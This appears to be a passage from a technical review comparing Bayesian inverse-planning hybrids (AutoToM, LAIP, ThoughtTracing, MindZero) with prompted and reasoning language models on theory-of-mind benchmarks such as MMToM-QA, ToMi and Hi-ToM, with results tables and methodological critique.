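AutoToM can save a great deal of computation by working backwards from the last timestep. In one MMToM-QA clip, Mark searches a kitchen for a salmon over 23 timesteps and is about to open the microwave. Using only the last timestep, AutoToM gives a probability of 0.998 that he thinks the salmon is in there.

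### Results on the five benchmarks

Besides MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, Zhang and colleagues used three text benchmarks.

- ToMi, with its Sally-Anne-style stories, has 1,000 questions. Of these, 400 ask where a character thinks an object is, and 400 ask where one character thinks another will look for it. The other 200 are about where the object is or was.
- BigToM has 1,200 questions about short everyday stories such as Kavya's. Forward questions ask what a character believes or will do, given what they have noticed. Backward questions give the character's action and ask about the belief behind it.
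- Hi-ToM has questions with up to four layers of belief. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used only the 200 questions about the shortest stories, with 40 at each level from zero layers to four.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The average counts every benchmark equally. SymbolicToM, SimToM and the three hybrids at the bottom all use GPT-4o, and o3-mini-high is o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort.

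| Method | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | ToMi | BigToM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.8 | 55.8 | 35.0 | 72.0 | 77.8 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 82.4 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.0 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 66.7 | 82.0 | 60.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 50.8 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 71.9 | 86.3 | 65.8 |
| SymbolicToM | – | – | 44.5 | 98.6 | – | – |
| SimToM | 51.0 | 47.6 | 71.0 | 79.9 | 77.5 | 65.4 |
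| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.7 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 54.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 74.2 |
| o3-mini-high | 64.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 86.9 | 73.9 |
| BIP-ALM | 56.2 | 33.9 | 14.5 | 55.6 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMP | 55.3 | 76.6 | 6.5 | 44.6 | 61.7 | 48.9 |
| AutoToM | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 88.3 | 86.9 | 82.4 |

AutoToM's average is 19 points higher than that of GPT-4o, its backend model. It beats GPT-4o on all five benchmarks, by between 4.5 points on BigToM and 39 on MMToM-QA. AutoToM also did much better than the two older hybrids, and its 83.0% on MMToM-QA is higher than the 76.7% BIP-ALM had achieved with a finetuned model.

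AutoToM has a higher average score than the reasoning models, but on four of the five benchmarks at least one of them tied with it or beat it. DeepSeek-R1 was ahead on ToMi, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on MuMA-ToM, and both Gemini and o3-mini-high on Hi-ToM. On BigToM, o3-mini-high had the same score as AutoToM. The gaps were only 11 questions out of 1,000 on ToMi, 10 out of 900 on MuMA-ToM, and 5 out of 200 between o3-mini-high and AutoToM on Hi-ToM. They could easily be due to chance, so it is fairest to call all four benchmarks ties between AutoToM and the best reasoning model.

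AutoToM had a clear lead only on MMToM-QA, where it scored 83.0% against 64.7% for o3-mini-high. Without this benchmark, its average lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking falls from 8.3 points to 3.1.

The reasoning models were much less consistent, though. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score of the three on ToMi but only 49.7% on MMToM-QA and 56.5% on Hi-ToM. AutoToM's lowest score was 72.5%, compared with 64.7% for o3-mini-high, 54.0% for Gemini and 49.7% for DeepSeek-R1. There was therefore good reason to choose AutoToM if you had to pick one system without knowing what kind of question would come up.

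### Goals, beliefs and layers of belief

Even on MMToM-QA, the reasoning models did fairly well on questions about beliefs, where o3-mini-high scored 88.7% and AutoToM 96.7%. On questions about goals, AutoToM scored 69.3%, while o3-mini-high scored 40.7%, DeepSeek-R1 36.3% and Gemini 34.7%. All three reasoning models scored below chance, so they were following some misleading pattern, as GPT-4V had. AutoToM mostly avoided this pattern but still scored far below people, who got 88.5%.

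GPT-5.4, a newer model, has the same weakness in a milder form. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) prompted it directly on three of the benchmarks in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* It scored 85.4% on MuMA-ToM and 87.0% on Hi-ToM, more than AutoToM had achieved with GPT-4o. On MMToM-QA, it answered 98.0% of the belief questions correctly but only 49.7% of the goal questions.

The backward questions in BigToM come closest to pure inverse planning from text, because they ask what belief would explain an action. Average scores across the true-belief and false-belief versions were 75.8% for AutoToM, 76.8% for o3-mini-high, 78.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 62.8% for GPT-4o. Bayesian calculation raised GPT-4o's score about as much as switching to a reasoning model would have.

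SimToM, which lacks this step from actions to beliefs, scored 75% on backward questions where the character has a false belief but only 25% where the character has a true one. One would expect these scores if it concluded three-quarters of the time that the character hadn't noticed the change, regardless of what the character did next.

ToMi and Hi-ToM mostly test whether a system can track who saw what, so the part of AutoToM that explains actions by goals has no role there. SimToM, a two-step prompt for this kind of tracking, raised GPT-4o's score on Hi-ToM from 50.0% to 71.0%, just below AutoToM's 72.5%. On the hardest Hi-ToM questions, with four layers of belief, AutoToM scored 55.0%, against 77.5% for o3-mini-high. There were only 40 of these questions, but the result does not support the idea that an explicit model helps most when the nesting is deepest.

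More recent work suggests that answering questions about these stories requires keeping careful track of who knows what. RecToM, the method in *Mind the Perspective* (2026), constructs each character's perspective in turn and updates the state by fixed rules. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on Hi-ToM with every language model in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.

Two details of the set-up may have favoured AutoToM. Hi-ToM questions come with 15 possible locations, and according to Liao and colleagues, AutoToM first removes those that the story doesn't mention. If the prompted models had to choose from all 15, their task was somewhat harder. AutoToM's prompts to GPT-4o also include rules that suit particular benchmarks. One rule is that a person who wants to hinder somebody is likely to say something different from what they believe. A system needs to know this to recognise Jessica's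 lie about the magazine in MuMA-ToM, and Zhang and colleagues don't report giving the rule to the prompted models. So although AutoToM chooses its own variables, people wrote part of its knowledge about how those variables are related.

### What the parts contribute and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues also tested five simpler versions of AutoToM. The first kept unlikely hypotheses, the second always used a standard POMDP with an observation, a belief and a goal, and the third couldn't add variables to its initial model. The fourth considered only the last timestep, and the fifth always considered every timestep. Token and call counts are averages per question over the five benchmarks.

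| Version | Average accuracy | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Tokens | Calls to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AutoToM | 82.4 | 83.0 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 10,000 | 27 |
| Keeps unlikely hypotheses | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 15,300 | 44 |
| Always a POMDP | 72.6 | 82.7 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 13,100 | 30 |
| Can't add variables | 77.5 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 66.5 | 9,300 | 24 |
| Last timestep only | 69.1 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 44.5 | 6,700 | 16 |
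| All timesteps | 77.9 | 76.2 | 79.3 | 69.0 | 19,000 | 47 |

Choosing the variables automatically helped most on MuMA-ToM, where the fixed POMDP scored about 31 points lower than the full system. A standard POMDP has no variable for what one person thinks another wants. On MMToM-QA, the fixed POMDP did as well as the full system. Choosing the variables automatically therefore makes AutoToM more widely applicable, but it can't explain AutoToM's one clear win over the reasoning models, which was on MMToM-QA.

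Combining evidence over time can't fully explain that win either. The version that considered only the last timestep scored 76.5% on MMToM-QA, well above o3-mini-high's 64.7%. Considering all timesteps lowered the score to 76.2% and increased token use from 8,000 to 44,500 per question.

With accurate probabilities, more evidence should improve the answers on average. Here it made them worse, which suggests that GPT-4o's scores contain errors that accumulate. If GPT-4o favoured the wrong object by 1.1 to 1 at every step, the odds for that object would be 6.7 to 1 after 20 steps. Starting from the end and stopping early limits this build-up.

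It may also help with questions like the one about Mary and the chips, where the opening of the cabinet tended to mislead BIP-ALM's language model. AutoToM starts with the closing of the door, and if that makes the answer certain enough, it never reaches the misleading step. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the drop in accuracy when AutoToM has to consider everything.

AutoToM uses an average of 10,000 tokens over 27 calls, or about 370 tokens per call. Most calls are short, with a single letter as the answer. Discarding unlikely hypotheses had little effect on accuracy but cut the number of tokens by about a third. It would have been useful to test GPT-4o with the same number of tokens, for instance by having it write long chains of reasoning or by taking a majority vote over many answers. Without that test, some of the 19-point gap between AutoToM and GPT-4o could come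 from more computation.

### Weaker backend models and a stricter test

AutoToM's benefits depend on how good its backend model is. Liao and colleagues ran its published code with two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and also prompted both models directly. The table gives AutoToM's score minus the score of the same model prompted directly, in percentage points. The GPT-4o figures come from the original experiment.

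| Backend model | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +39.0 | +17.9 | +22.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.8 | −10.6 | −14.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +27.7 | −17.7 | −9.5 |

AutoToM still helped on MMToM-QA, but both small models did better without it on the other two benchmarks. With InternVL3.5-8B, AutoToM scored 30.1% on MuMA-ToM, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing.

A single question can require dozens of judgments about observations, beliefs and actions. AutoToM multiplies the results, so a model that often gets these judgments wrong can answer incorrectly even when it would have guessed correctly from the whole story. On Hi-ToM, AutoToM also used an average of 225,000 tokens per question with Qwen3-VL-8B and 323,000 with InternVL3.5-8B, compared with 12,000 for GPT-4o. One likely reason is that the small models' answers remained too uncertain, so AutoToM kept adding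 variables and timesteps.

Liao and colleagues also tested whether AutoToM with GPT-4o keeps track of who saw what. They adapted 50 scenes from Hi-ToM and made four versions of each. In every version, a character sees an object in one place, and then somebody moves it. The versions differ in which of two places the object goes to and whether the character sees the move. The new location should affect the character's belief if they see the move, but not if they miss it.

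AutoToM answered 57.5% of the belief questions correctly and GPT-4o 57.0%. This was much closer than on the original Hi-ToM questions with one layer of belief, where AutoToM had led by 75.0% to 65.0%. AutoToM was more consistent, answering all four versions correctly in 18% of the scenes, compared with 6% for GPT-4o. Both identified the object's real location correctly almost every time.

The test has its own bias, because Liao and colleagues designed it to demonstrate a rival method, PIP-ToM, which scored 98.5%. The scenes were event logs, which PIP-ToM is built to process, whereas AutoToM's prompts are written for stories.

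PIP-ToM is another hybrid, but it relies more on hand-written rules than AutoToM does. It keeps a separate record of what each character saw, heard and did, and how they learned it. It then multiplies the language model's scores by preset factors, above 1 for evidence that supports a hypothesis and below 1 for evidence against it. With GPT-4o, it scored 95.0% on MMToM-QA, 92.6% on MuMA-ToM and 95.0% on Hi-ToM. When Liao and colleagues removed the factors and the rules for choosing them, its score on MMToM-QA fell to 83.6%, about the same as AutoToM's. These rules depend on the type of question, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that new mental states may require new rules. PIP-ToM thus gains accuracy on known tasks by giving up some of the generality that AutoToM was meant to provide.

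### Agreement with human judgments

AutoToM produces a probability for each hypothesis, so Zhang and colleagues could also compare it with human ratings. They wrote captions for six mazes from the 2009 study by Baker and colleagues and seven food-truck scenarios from the 2017 study. The captions describe the positions, what the agent can see, and its movements, but not its thoughts. The prompted models received the same captions and gave ratings. The table shows the correlations with human judgments.

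| Judgment | AutoToM | GPT-4o | o3-mini-high | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes: goals | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

In the mazes, where the agent knows the location of everything, both reasoning models matched people's judgments slightly better than AutoToM did. Those judgments are easy to match, since even the crude last-movement rule came close to them in the 2009 study.

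In the food-truck scenarios, which involve false beliefs, AutoToM did best on both desires and beliefs. The ratings from o3-mini-high were unrelated to people's belief judgments, but those from Gemini, another reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.60 with them.

In the LIRAS experiment, o3 had to read the food-truck scenes from pictures and reached 0.52 on beliefs. Here the models were given captions instead, and o3-mini-high still failed, so poor vision can't be the only reason reasoning models have trouble with these scenes.

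There are two reasons for caution. First, Zhang and colleagues used only seven scenarios, choosing one from each of the original study's seven types. Second, the prompts that AutoToM uses to score actions state that the agent is approximately rational. This assumption is fair and fits the human ratings, but a prompted model that wasn't told this would have had to infer it.

### Helping in a simulated household

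The last experiment tests goal assistance on the Online Watch-And-Help benchmark, where a simulated person does one of four chores: setting the table, putting food in the fridge, preparing a simple meal or loading the dishwasher. A helper watches and tries to help the person finish faster. It knows the four types of chore but not the exact goal. The fridge chore alone has 368 possible goals, because the person may want to put away one to three of four kinds of food, with two to five items of each chosen kind.

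There are no answer options here, so AutoToM has to generate possible goals itself. It keeps up to 20 guesses, each with a weight. After each action the person takes, it multiplies every weight by the probability of that action under the guessed goal, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It drops every guess with a weight below 10%, which leaves at most ten, and GPT-4o generates replacements. This method, called Sequential Monte Carlo, updates the estimate of the goal without starting again at each step.

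Zhang and colleagues ran 20 episodes three times each, using the same planner for every helper. When AutoToM inferred the goal, the average speedup was 27.7%, so a chore that takes the person 60 steps alone would take about 47. When GPT-4o inferred it, the speedup was 6.8%, or about 56 steps. A helper that picked a goal at random achieved 6.3%, but it slowed the person down in half the episodes.

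The gap is large, but GPT-4o had less information than AutoToM. At each timestep, GPT-4o proposed 20 goals from the current state and action alone, while AutoToM's weights also reflected earlier actions. For example, if the person opens the fridge and closes it without taking anything, they probably don't want the food in it. AutoToM can still use this evidence several steps later, but GPT-4o no longer has it at the next step. A helper that gave GPT-4o the full list of actions would have shown how much of the gap comes from memory and how much from the Bayesian calculation. The experiment also had no helper that knew the true goal, so it is unclear how far above 27.7% a method could score.

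Zhang and colleagues left out reasoning models because these models took more than a minute per timestep. Over a 47-step chore, the person would have waited more than 45 minutes in total.

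## Inverse planning carried out by the language model itself: ThoughtTracing and LAIP

Like AutoToM, the hybrids LAIP and ThoughtTracing have no planner and get their likelihoods from a language model. In LAIP (LLM-Augmented Inverse Planning), a language model predicts what a person would do under each hypothesis, and a program does the arithmetic. ThoughtTracing keeps a few written guesses about the person's thoughts, weights them, and passes a summary to the language model, which answers the question.

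All the information these systems have about people comes from the backend model, so a separate calculation can help only if that model doesn't already infer what its own predictions imply.

### Testing GPT-4o's predictions against its inferences

John Muchovej and colleagues tested this for GPT-4o in a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* is a longer version of that paper.

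In their main scenario, ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character can't see inside but has a belief about what each container holds, and likes one of the fruits or both. There are nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents, which makes 243 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o predicted which container the character would open, and the researchers used its probabilities for the words "box" and "basket" as its action probabilities. They then reversed the task, giving GPT-4o the action and asking for the character's beliefs, desires or both.

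Suppose the character believes that the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and walks to the basket. Suppose GPT-4o had given this walk a probability of 0.90 if the character likes only apples, 0.10 if the character likes both fruits, and 0.02 if the character likes only oranges. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.88 that the character likes only apples. If GPT-4o's direct answer is that the character probably likes both, that answer contradicts its predictions.

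In ContainerWorld, GPT-4o's direct estimates did not correlate positively with the estimates obtained by inverting its predictions, whether for beliefs, desires or both together. The researchers repeated the test in MovieWorld, which has the same logical structure but replaces the fruits with film genres and the walk with a 90-minute wait. The correlations in MovieWorld were 0.03 for beliefs, 0.13 for beliefs and desires together, and 0.57 for desires alone, so GPT-4o's inferences about desires were partly consistent with its predictions.

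The easier criterion is that an inferred mental state should lead GPT-4o to predict the observed action. In MovieWorld, the inferred states met this criterion between 81% and 89% of the time, but there are only two possible actions, and many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same one.

Explicit inversion can therefore change GPT-4o's answer, but the quality of the new answer depends on the predictions being inverted. GPT-4o's predictions were mostly sensible, since in both scenarios they agreed best with a model of a rational agent. But its predictions in one scenario correlated at only 0.48 with those for the matching cases in the other, so a hybrid that inverted them could reach different conclusions about the same problem when it was presented in a different story.

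The comparison also depends on the prior. A model that assumes most people like both fruits could disagree with an inversion based on equal priors and still be consistent. The researchers tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024. They expect other language models to behave similarly, but a reasoning model could write out the predictions before inferring anything from them.

### LAIP: predictions from the model, Bayes' rule outside it

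LAIP starts with a list of hypotheses from the language model, 20 in the main experiments. At each step, it calls the model separately for each hypothesis to reason about the person's situation and give a probability for every available action. A program rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and applies Bayes' rule once the person has acted. Because the probabilities add up to 1, they are proper likelihoods, unlike LIMP's scores.

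Gelpí and colleagues adapted the food-truck scenario into a text about three restaurants. A man passes an open Chinese restaurant, walks far enough to see the Japanese one, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The Mexican restaurant is also open. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, he most likely prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it is open, no firm order of preference explains his route.

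The reference model, which calculates the exact posterior without a language model, assumes that people move at random with probability 0.01. A man who preferred Chinese food would therefore almost never walk past the Chinese restaurant, so the step past it alone favours Japanese food over Chinese by more than 90 to 1.

Using GPT-4o, LAIP gave the preference order Japanese, Chinese, Mexican a posterior of 48.4% when the Japanese restaurant was closed, compared with 11.9% for chain-of-thought and 1.2% for direct prompting. Each of the 20 hypotheses started at 5%, so direct prompting lowered the probability of the best explanation. When the restaurant was open, LAIP gave this order 0.3% and gave a combined 41.8% to three hypotheses in which the man chooses at random, by convenience or according to his later plans.

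Gelpí and colleagues then tested seven language models on ten routes. The table gives the correlation between each method's probabilities and those of the reference model. In the third column, the language model also does the final Bayesian calculation. In the fourth, it carries out all of LAIP's steps in response to a single prompt.

| Backend model | Full LAIP | Model calculates the posterior | All steps in one prompt | Chain-of-thought | Direct prompt |
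|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | – | – | – |

LAIP helped every model, but which models gained most depends on the comparison. Moving the final calculation out of the language model made a large difference to GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Gemma 2 but none to GPT-4o. Gelpí and colleagues conclude from this that smaller models benefit more.

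The pattern is different when LAIP is compared with ordinary prompting, where it helped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini more than Llama 3 8B and Mixtral. A program can correct a weak model's arithmetic, but not its poor predictions of what people will do. LAIP raised the correlation over a direct prompt by 1.06 for GPT-4o mini, 0.72 for GPT-4o, 0.66 for Llama 3 8B and 0.58 for Mixtral. The gains over chain-of-thought were 0.99, 0.68, 0.51 and 0.62, in the same order. Relative to a direct prompt, LAIP also reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, by 87% for GPT-4o and 90% for GPT-4o mini, but by only 25% for Llama 3 8B and Mixtral.

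A single prompt listing LAIP's steps also recovered much of the gain for GPT-4o, raising its correlation from 0.26 with ordinary chain-of-thought to 0.80 with no outside calculation. For a strong model, then, much of LAIP's value comes from the instruction to predict actions under each hypothesis before choosing between them. The baselines' task was also awkward because they had to state 20 probabilities at once. GPT-4o might have done better if asked only which food the man preferred. The experiment had no human participants, so it measured performance only against the reference model.

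LAIP's largest improvement came on MMToM-QA. On the benchmark's 300 questions about goals, LAIP with GPT-4 scored 67.5%, while GPT-4 alone scored 34.0%. On questions like the one about Mary and the chips, the score rose from 2.7% to 80.4%, without the finetuning that BIP-ALM had needed. One likely reason is that LAIP's model predicts what someone who wants chips would do on finding them before it is given the fact that Mary closed the door. But on questions that state a false belief, LAIP scored 46.6%, which is no better than guessing and barely above GPT-4's 42.7%.

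Gelpí and colleagues also tried LAIP without a fixed list of actions. In their scenario, Carol watches her colleague Alice choose lunch four times and must infer what food Alice likes. Only one choice reflects Alice's tastes, because the others are made in circumstances such as being ill or in a small town with only fast food and doughnuts. LAIP assigned a combined probability of 0.37 to Alice liking Thai and Indian food, while direct prompting assigned 0.05 and put most of its probability on comfort food, cheap meals and simple home cooking.

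Alice's actual choice may not be among the six actions LAIP predicts, so the program compares the wording of her choice with that of each prediction. It gives each predicted action a share of the evidence proportional to exp(similarity), where similarity is at most 1. This weakens the evidence considerably. If the right prediction has a similarity of 0.9 to Alice's choice and the other five have 0.3, the right one gets a share of only 0.27 and the others get 0.15 each. The odds between a hypothesis that gave the right action a probability of 0.90 and one that gave it 0.02 should be 45 to 1, but they come out at about 1.7 to 1.

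*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot system similar in structure to LAIP. The robot and a person build something together, and the robot has to infer the person's target. A language model predicts the person's actions for each candidate target. It then judges how well the predictions fit what the person did, whereas LAIP uses the predicted probabilities directly.

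### ThoughtTracing: a particle filter made of sentences

A particle filter is a form of Sequential Monte Carlo, the method AutoToM used to track goals in the household experiment. It keeps a limited number of weighted guesses, called particles, about something hidden that changes over time. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it resamples, replacing unlikely guesses with copies of likely ones. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents ThoughtTracing, in which each particle is a short text about what a person is thinking.

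The program first divides a story into the person's actions and everything else, and the language model records what the person perceived at each point. The model then writes four hypotheses with equal weights. At each later step, it updates every hypothesis and rates how probable the person's action is under it, choosing from six options from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". Kim and colleagues found that these ratings worked better than the model's token probabilities.

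The program resamples the hypotheses when the effective sample size falls below 2. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, so it is 4 when the four hypotheses have equal weights and 1 when a single hypothesis has all the weight. Suppose the ratings are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The weights are then 0.75, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083, and the effective sample size is 1.7. The program therefore draws four hypotheses at random from the current set, with probabilities equal to the weights, and on average three of the four are copies of the first. With ratings of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective sample size would be 2.4 and the set would stay as it is. If the hypotheses become too similar, the model paraphrases them, which changes the wording but not necessarily the idea.

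At the end, the language model writes a weighted summary of the hypotheses for each step, and the program inserts the summaries into the story. The model receives the question only after that. Unlike BIP-ALM and LIMP, ThoughtTracing therefore doesn't depend on answer options, but the right goal may never appear among its four hypotheses.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that shares control with a person. Its language model proposes goals in many parallel calls, and the program groups those with the same meaning. Goals proposed only once usually drop out, and each remaining goal's starting weight is its share of the remaining proposals. If six proposals are about making coffee, three about washing a cup and one about watering plants, the plants goal drops out, coffee starts at 6/9 and the cup starts at 3/9.

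ThoughtTracing is a loose version of a particle filter. The model updates each hypothesis after seeing an action, then weights the hypothesis by how likely it makes that same action. If David opens a stove, all four hypotheses may say that he expects to find something there, and all four will make his action look likely. A full particle filter corrects for this by accounting for how likely the model was to propose each hypothesis. Kim and colleagues left out the correction because most commercial interfaces don't provide the necessary probabilities. Their formula also bases each new weight on the latest action alone, so earlier evidence carries over only through resampling and the text of the hypotheses.

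### What ThoughtTracing adds

Kim and colleagues tested ThoughtTracing on four benchmarks. One was a version of ToMi with more varied wording. Another, FANToM, consists of conversations that people join and leave, so some miss what others hear. A model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. For MMToM-QA, they used 200 text-only questions and replaced the names of objects and rooms with letters, because some objects were in strange places.

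Kim and colleagues also had 510 people check part of BigToM. Average agreement was only 68% on backward questions about true beliefs and 79% on those about false beliefs. Some of the mistakes that AutoToM and the reasoning models made on backward questions may therefore be due to flaws in the questions. Kim and colleagues kept only the 249 questions with agreement above 90%.

Each cell in the table gives the score without and then with ThoughtTracing, in per cent.

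| Backend model and prompt | ToMi, reworded | BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 59.5 → 76.0 | 98.0 → 98.8 | 11.1 → 41.5 | 56.5 → 60.0 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 67.0 → 74.3 | 98.0 → 99.2 | 40.7 → 54.7 | 56.0 → 69.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct | 57.3 → 71.3 | 96.4 → 99.2 | 0.0 → 9.4 | 47.0 → 44.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, chain-of-thought | 64.5 → 77.0 | 92.4 → 77.0 | 11.3 → 17.0 | 47.0 → 58.0 |
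| Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | 54.8 → 74.3 | 98.0 → 98.0 | 1.9 → 30.2 | 50.0 → 54.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, chain-of-thought | 58.3 → 61.5 | 74.3 → 87.6 | 17.0 → 45.3 | 51.0 → 64.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, direct | 57.3 → 74.3 | 94.0 → 97.2 | 0.0 → 1.9 | 41.5 → 46.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, chain-of-thought | 67.8 → 76.0 | 96.4 → 96.4 | 1.9 → 32.1 | 41.5 → 53.0 |

ThoughtTracing usually helped, but not in every case, contrary to Kim and colleagues' claim. It lowered Llama's score on MMToM-QA with a direct prompt and on BigToM with chain-of-thought. One of the larger gains is also doubtful. For GPT-4o with chain-of-thought on MMToM-QA, the paper reports 82.3% on beliefs and 56.1% on goals but 56.0% overall, which is lower than either part. If the two parts are right, the overall score was about 69% and ThoughtTracing did not improve it.

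ThoughtTracing's gains on ToMi come almost entirely from its notes on what the person perceived. The full method raised the scores of GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini by 16.5, 14.0 and 19.5 points, and removing the notes lowered them by 16.2, 12.8 and 19.5. Giving all hypotheses equal weights lowered scores by only 1.8 to 4.3 points. This would be expected, since actions in ToMi give no evidence about beliefs, and it means ThoughtTracing succeeds there in much the same way as SimToM. On MMToM-QA, where actions do matter, the weights added 4 points for GPT-4o, 2 for Llama and 9 for Gemini.

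ThoughtTracing did badly at inferring goals from actions, which is the main purpose of inverse planning. With a direct prompt, it raised all four models' scores on MMToM-QA's belief questions by 4 to 10 points but lowered their scores on the goal questions by 2 to 15 points. When a person repeatedly came across an object and left it alone, the models often hypothesized that the person was looking for that object. GPT-4 had made the same mistake about Mary and the chips. Weighting the hypotheses can't correct this mistake if all four contain it.

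### Longer reasoning without better answers

Kim and colleagues compared ThoughtTracing with several reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which have a setting for how much reasoning they do before answering. In the table, true-belief questions are about characters who know where the object is.

| Model | ToMi: false belief | ToMi: true belief | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals |
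|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 98.5 | 37.0 | 96.1 | 57.1 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 95.1 | 59.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 | 37.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 94.2 | 42.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 97.1 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 73.5 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o, direct | 38.5 | 80.5 | 74.5 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o with ThoughtTracing | 84.5 | 67.5 | 78.4 | 37.8 |

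On ToMi, more reasoning made o3-mini much better at questions about false beliefs and much worse at those about true ones, so its average stayed at about 64%. At high effort, it seems to have treated nearly every character as mistaken, including most of those who weren't. On a test with only false-belief questions, this would have looked like near-perfect theory of mind. GPT-4o did better on true beliefs than on false ones, and ThoughtTracing narrowed the gap.

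Longer answers were not reliably better. On ToMi, all the reasoning models wrote more for questions about beliefs than for factual ones, and more when wrong than when right. DeepSeek-R1 went through an average of 9.7 separate lines of thought in wrong answers and 6.2 in right ones. On MMToM-QA, wrong answers were not longer than right ones. Such comparisons can mislead because a hard question may cause both a long answer and a mistake. Comparing effort settings is a better test, and the results were mixed. Going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's score on MMToM-QA from 55.0% to 71.5% and o1's on ToMi from 67.8% to 73.0%, but did not change o1's score of 76.5% on MMToM-QA.

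GPT-4o with ThoughtTracing and chain-of-thought scored 69.0% on MMToM-QA, the same as o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, and used less than half as many output tokens. The difference in total tokens is probably smaller, because ThoughtTracing makes many calls and each one has to include the story so far.

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to social reasoning is too strong for o1. On MMToM-QA, o1 beat every model with ThoughtTracing and did best on goals, where GPT-4o with ThoughtTracing stayed below 43% even with chain-of-thought. On ToMi, the best score with ThoughtTracing was only four points above o1's. A later study, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), attributes the gains of reasoning models to finding the correct solution more reliably, not to a new way of reasoning about minds.

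## A rematch with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3: MindZero

AutoToM can need dozens of language model calls to answer one question, which is too slow for a helper that has to keep up with a person. MindZero is meant to keep the benefits of inverse planning without those calls. During training, a planner or a large language model checks how well a small model's guesses about a person explain what the person did. After training, the small model produces its guesses and their probabilities by itself, in one pass.

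Zhang and colleagues presented MindZero at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They compared it with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and also ran AutoToM and ThoughtTracing on these newer models. Four of MindZero's six authors had also worked on AutoToM, but a different Zhang is the first author of each paper.

### A reward for good explanations

MindZero receives the person's actions so far and the state of the scene at each step. It responds with a list of hypotheses about the person's goal or belief, each with a probability q, and these probabilities add up to 1. The reward for the list is:

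reward = the sum, over all hypotheses, of q × [log P(actions | hypothesis) + log P(hypothesis)] − the sum of q × log q

The two terms in brackets are the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior. The last term is the entropy of the list. AutoToM penalizes entropy because it stops once an answer is certain enough. MindZero rewards entropy, which keeps the model from becoming certain too early.

Suppose a person has taken two plates out of a cupboard and may be setting the table for two or for three. If the prior times the likelihood is 0.06 for the first hypothesis and 0.02 for the second, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, a model gets a reward of −2.53 if it reports these probabilities, −2.67 if it assigns 0.5 to each hypothesis, and −2.81 if it assigns 1 to the first.

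For any list of hypotheses, the split from Bayes' rule gives the highest reward. With that split, the reward equals the logarithm of the sum of the products, here log(0.06 + 0.02). The model can raise its reward by finding hypotheses that explain the actions better or by weighting them according to Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this quantity the evidence lower bound and use it to approximate posteriors that take too much computation to calculate.

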